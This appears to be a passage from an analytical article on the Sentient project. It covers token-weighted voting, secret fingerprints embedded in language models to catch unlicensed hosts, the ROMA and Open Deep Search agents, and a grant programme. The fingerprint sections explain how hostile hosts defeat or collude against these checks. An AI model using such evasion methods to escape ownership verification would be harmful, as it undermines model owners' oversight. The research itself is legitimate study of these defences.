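Both points have some merit, but the first doesn't require votes in proportion to wealth. Sentient had already tried another defence in its own mint, where applicants had to prove they were human. Such tests are imperfect, and people can be hired to pass them, but they are meant to give each person one vote. Oh and colleagues also mention requiring anyone who submits training data to put up a stake, and letting others challenge the submission. A small deposit, the same for everyone, could discourage spam without giving rich members more votes, though someone would still have to decide the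 challenges.

The argument from commitment is weaker. A large holder has a strong reason to care about what the tokens are worth, which is separate from what a model should believe. In Dobby's case the two may conflict, because people who hold a lot of crypto gain when others buy it, and they would be voting on whether a chatbot should tell its users to buy Bitcoin.

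## Tests of the fingerprints, and the turn to agents and grants, 2025 to 2026

OML 1.0 needs many fingerprints, the secret questions that provers use to catch hosts who hide their queries. A host that loses its deposit after answering one can block that question and warn other hosts, so an owner has to assume that each fingerprint works only once.

At that rate an owner quickly runs out of fingerprints. Older methods that taught a model random answers to natural questions noticeably damaged the model beyond about 256 fingerprints, which is too few for one round of 500 checks.

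### Perinucleus sampling

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) raised the limit to 24,576 fingerprints. They suspected that random answers damage a model because it has to change so much to learn them. After the words "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", most writers would continue with "in". Teaching a model to continue with "webcams" distorts a lot of what it has learned about English. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, picks an answer that is unusual but still sensible.

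The owner first has a language model write the opening of an ordinary sentence. The model the owner wants to protect then ranks every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by probability. The most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, form the nucleus. To start the secret answer, the owner picks one at random from the three tokens ranked just below the nucleus. For the sentence about proteins, the secret answer begins with "as" and goes on to mention enzymes.

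The owner then fine-tunes the model to give these answers, using two methods to limit how much it changes. After each training step, the owner moves the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text generated by the original model, to help preserve its earlier behaviour.

Nasery and colleagues used this method to put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss in its average score on six standard tests. That would be enough for 49 rounds of 500 checks. But hosts often fine-tune models for their own purposes, which erases some fingerprints. After fine-tuning on a common set of instruction examples, 77% of 1,024 fingerprints survived, and a little over 60% of 8,192. As the owner adds more fingerprints, a smaller share survives, but the total number that survive still rises. Fine-tuning on more data erases more fingerprints.

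The restraints make fingerprints easier to erase. Without them, 97% of the 1,024 fingerprints survived, but the model's average test score was 58.0 instead of 61.1. Nasery and colleagues chose the more capable model, which makes sense for an owner who wants anyone to be able to host it.

### The risk of accusing an innocent host

Because the secret answers are sensible, an unrelated model will sometimes give one by chance. The probability of wrongly claiming a model is at most

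exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

where M is the number of questions, m is the number of matches the owner requires, and k is the number of words from which the owner picked each answer. The pick was random and secret, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in k chance of matching it. With 100 questions and k = 3, that is about 33 matches on average. If the owner requires 60, the formula gives exp(−14.2), which is less than one in a million.

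A guilty host may also fall short of 60 matches. If 77% of the fingerprints have survived, its model will match about 77 times, so the owner can be confident. If only 60% have survived, the host will fall short about half the time. The owner could instead ask 200 questions and require 110 matches. That would catch the host more than nine times in ten, with even less risk of accusing an innocent one, but each accusation would use up 200 fingerprints.

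This also complicates the fines in OML 1.0, where a single unreported match can cost a host its deposit. Suppose a company legitimately runs a different model for 1% of its customers and doesn't report those questions to Sentient. In 500 checks, about five would reach the other model. With k = 3, the chance that all five answers match could be as high as 1 in 243, and the chance of at least one match is much higher. Picking from ten words instead of three would reduce the chance of all five matching to 1 in 100,000, and in the paper's tests this had almost no effect on the model's performance.

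Nasery and colleagues also improved the defence against hosts who pool their copies. Cheng and colleagues had no practical defence against colluders who choose their replies cleverly. The newer scheme gives each fingerprint to a random selection of copies and accuses the host whose copy accounts for the most matches. With 2,048 copies and three hosts colluding, about 500 fingerprints in each copy were enough to identify one of the three almost every time. The guarantee depends on colluders giving the normal answer whenever their copies agree. In theory, going from two colluders to three also multiplies the number of fingerprints needed by about 20. However, three colluders have to run three models to answer each customer, so large coalitions would probably lose money.

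### When the host is hostile

All these survival rates come from hosts who changed the model for ordinary reasons. In September 2025 Nasery, Contente and colleagues, some of them Sentient researchers, found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a hostile host could defeat all or most of the checks in each of ten fingerprint schemes while keeping the model useful. Perinucleus had a failure rate of 100%.

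This changes a cheating host's chance of escaping, which was (1 − a)ⁿ for n checks if the host left a share a of its queries unreported. If a share s of the checks fail even when they reach an unreported query, each check catches the host with probability a(1 − s), and the chance of escape becomes

(1 − a(1 − s))ⁿ

For a host that hides 1% of its queries, the results are as follows.

| Share of checks that fail (s) | Chance of escaping 500 checks | Checks needed to cut that chance to 0.7% |
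|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 500 |
| 0.23 (1,024 fingerprints after ordinary fine-tuning) | 2% | about 650 |
| 0.5 | 8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 61% | about 5,000 |
| 1 | 100% | no number is enough |

An owner can make up for moderate losses by asking more questions, which is a good reason to have thousands of fingerprints. Once every check fails, extra fingerprints don't help, and a host could report nothing and keep its deposit. Even at s = 0.9, the formula favours the owner because it treats one match as proof. A host that reported nothing would match only about 10 questions in 100, far below the 60 the owner needs to accuse it safely.

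The result doesn't rule out fingerprinting in general, because the study covered chat models and left out reasoning models, models that use tools, and some schemes without the same weaknesses. But it does mean that Sentient's published scheme can't support fines against determined cheats, the people the fines are meant for. Sentient published a blog post about the study, and Coinone lists that post among the project's main disclosures of the year.

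In the September paper, Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations. Fingerprint questions should look like ordinary ones, and the secret answers shouldn't stand out in the model's probabilities. Verifiers should stop relying on word-for-word recall. Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and nobody should be able to discover them by questioning the model. Perinucleus was designed to meet only the first in full.

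Other researchers have since proposed repairs. *iSeal* (November 2025) addresses a thief who controls both the weights and the way the model runs. It accepts answers similar to the secret one instead of requiring an exact match, in line with the third recommendation. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) leaves the model unmodified and looks for questions, each with a restricted set of answers, that the model already answers distinctively. This avoids damaging the model, but every copy would presumably respond in the same way. An owner could therefore recognise the model but not identify the host that leaked it, which OML 1.0 requires in order to impose a fine.

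### From models to agents

Sentient meanwhile moved away from models. The nine models on the Sentient Foundation's Hugging Face page are all versions of Dobby, and Sentient's later software is mostly agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as web search and acts on what it finds.

The first major agent was a search agent, which Alzubi, Brooks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Deep Search*. It turns a vague question into several better ones, so a question about speeding up home internet becomes searches about Wi-Fi signal, bandwidth and latency. It then reads the most promising pages and can run calculations before it answers. Community volunteers wrote 200 worked examples to show one version how to reason, but the agent ran on other companies' language models, either DeepSeek-R1 or Meta's Llama, and got its search results from the service serper.dev.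 *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025), an independent survey, lists Open Deep Search as a system that relies on prompting and has no training data of its own.

With DeepSeek-R1, Open Deep Search scored 75.3% on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview scored 65.6%. On SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, OpenAI's model led by 90.0% to 88.3%. How much the agent added to DeepSeek-R1 is less clear. Alzubi and colleagues report that the model alone scored 82.4% on SimpleQA and 30.1% on FRAMES, but Sentient's next agent paper gives the model's SimpleQA score as 30.1%. The most likely explanation is that the first paper swapped the two numbers. If so, the agent helped far more on SimpleQA than Sentient claimed, and the apparent gain on FRAMES from 30.1% to 75.3% is an error.

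The next paper, *ROMA* (February 2026), describes a general framework for long tasks. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of the Chilean and Swedish pension systems. One component decides that the task is too big to do at once, and a second splits it into research on Chile, research on Sweden and a comparison that depends on both. Other components research the two countries in parallel, splitting the work further if necessary, and a final one condenses the results. Each call to the model handles a small piece, and the user can trace a mistake to the step that caused it.

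| Test | Model inside ROMA | ROMA | That model alone | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 (conflicting web evidence) | GLM-4.6 | 45.9% | 14.5% | Kimi-Researcher, 36.0% |
| FRAMES (facts from several pages) | GLM-4.6 | 82.3% | 71.2% | Kimi-Researcher, 78.8% |
| SimpleQA (single facts) | GLM-4.6 | 93.9% | 91.9% | Liner Pro Reasoning, 95.3% |
| EQ-Bench (long-form writing) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.8 | 73.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.8 |

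The SEAL-0 result is the most impressive, because the same open model did three times as well inside ROMA. But SEAL-0 has only 111 questions, so the lead over Kimi-Researcher is 11 questions, and Sentient did not run Kimi-Researcher itself. ROMA also got its search results through OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so its score reflects an open model combined with a closed lab's search service.

The writing result is weaker. It is the best of five runs, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which *ROMA* acknowledges may favour models in the Claude family. ROMA scored 71.9 with its original prompts, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's score without ROMA. The score improved after GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed better prompts, Claude chose among them and GPT-5 merged the winners. Models from three closed labs therefore helped an open model match Claude. The finished prompts are valuable because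 they are public and anyone can reuse them, but the result is poor evidence that open AI can do without closed labs.

The agents also depart from Sentient's original idea of loyalty. Neither needs an owner's permission to answer, and each agent's underlying model gets its values from whoever trained it.

### GRID and the SENT token

GRID is Sentient's planned marketplace for agents, models and data. According to CoinDesk, customers pay the builders in SENT. Coinone writes that products earn more token rewards when holders stake more SENT on them, and that use and revenue also count. Open-source developers could therefore earn income without relying on fingerprints. However, Coinone's disclosure sheet lists a total supply of 34,359,738,368 tokens, all already issued. The rewards must therefore come from tokens the project has held back, and only paying customers would bring in new money. Open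 Deep Search and ROMA are free to download, so nobody needs SENT to use them.

Coinone says the token was first issued on 27 May 2025 and names all three of Sentient's legal entities as the bodies behind it. It lists no security audit. An undated price page from The Block, a crypto news site, shows about 7.2 billion tokens in circulation, a fifth of the total, with a market value of $98.7 million.

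Own Your Mind, an unsigned site that rates crypto-AI projects, sets out how Sentient planned to divide the supply: 44% for the community, 19.55% for the wider ecosystem, 2% for a public sale, 22% for the team and 12.45% for investors. These allocations don't show who holds the tokens today. But if the team and investors eventually staked everything due to them, community members and public buyers would have to stake about three quarters of their own tokens to match them in a vote.

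Own Your Mind reported in spring 2026 that voting with staked SENT had not begun, that GRID's main network was not running, and that the founding team and the Foundation still made all the decisions. The source is weak, but its account is specific and fits a project whose tokens will take seven years to enter circulation.

### The $42 million programme

At its launch in February 2026, the Sentient Foundation cited Linux as its precedent and promised grants for developers. It launched a $42 million program to fund them in June. The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026) explains the figure as a reference to 42, the fictional answer to "life, the universe, and everything". The backers include Alibaba Cloud, Franklin Templeton, Princeton, which employs Viswanath, and the Indian Institute of Science, which employs Tyagi.

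The programme has two tracks. A Chinese version of the announcement, 中华网's *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026), describes grants for researchers, independent developers and public-interest projects. The foundation takes no claim on what grant recipients build. Startups can apply for investment instead. Neither article includes the split of the $42 million between the tracks. If $40 million went to startups, the programme would mostly be a venture fund focused on open-source AI.

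Applicants need only one important component to be open. A company could keep its model's weights private and still qualify if it published, for example, a widely used tool for running the model. The rule is practical for businesses that need something to sell, but it would allow the Foundation to fund a small closed lab.

### The gap with closed labs

In February the Foundation said that open models could already match or beat closed ones. It was more careful in June. In the announcement carried by 中华网, Sachi Kamiya, the Foundation's director of venture and growth, spoke of what should happen when open models catch up with the frontier, which implies that they hadn't yet.

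Both statements are defensible. An open model can beat some closed models at some tasks. In the writing scores that *ROMA* takes from a public leaderboard, the open model Kimi K2.5 gets 74.9, just ahead of GPT-5.2 and well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overall, though, the best open-weight models in December 2026 were still some months behind the strongest closed ones, and *ROMA*'s main comparisons are with systems from 2025.

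Sentient can't afford to close that gap by training a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, now several generations old, had cost more than $100 million, which is more than Sentient's whole seed round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) valued the OpenAI foundation's shareholding at roughly $130 billion. Sentient's seed round and grant programme together come to about a thousandth of that, though shares aren't a training budget. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, which is more than Sentient's entire programme for open AGI.

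Agents are a sensible choice for an organisation of Sentient's size. On a hard test, ROMA could triple the score of a model that someone else had paid to train. But Sentient depends on companies such as DeepSeek to keep publishing their weights, and $42 million wouldn't pay for a replacement if they stopped.
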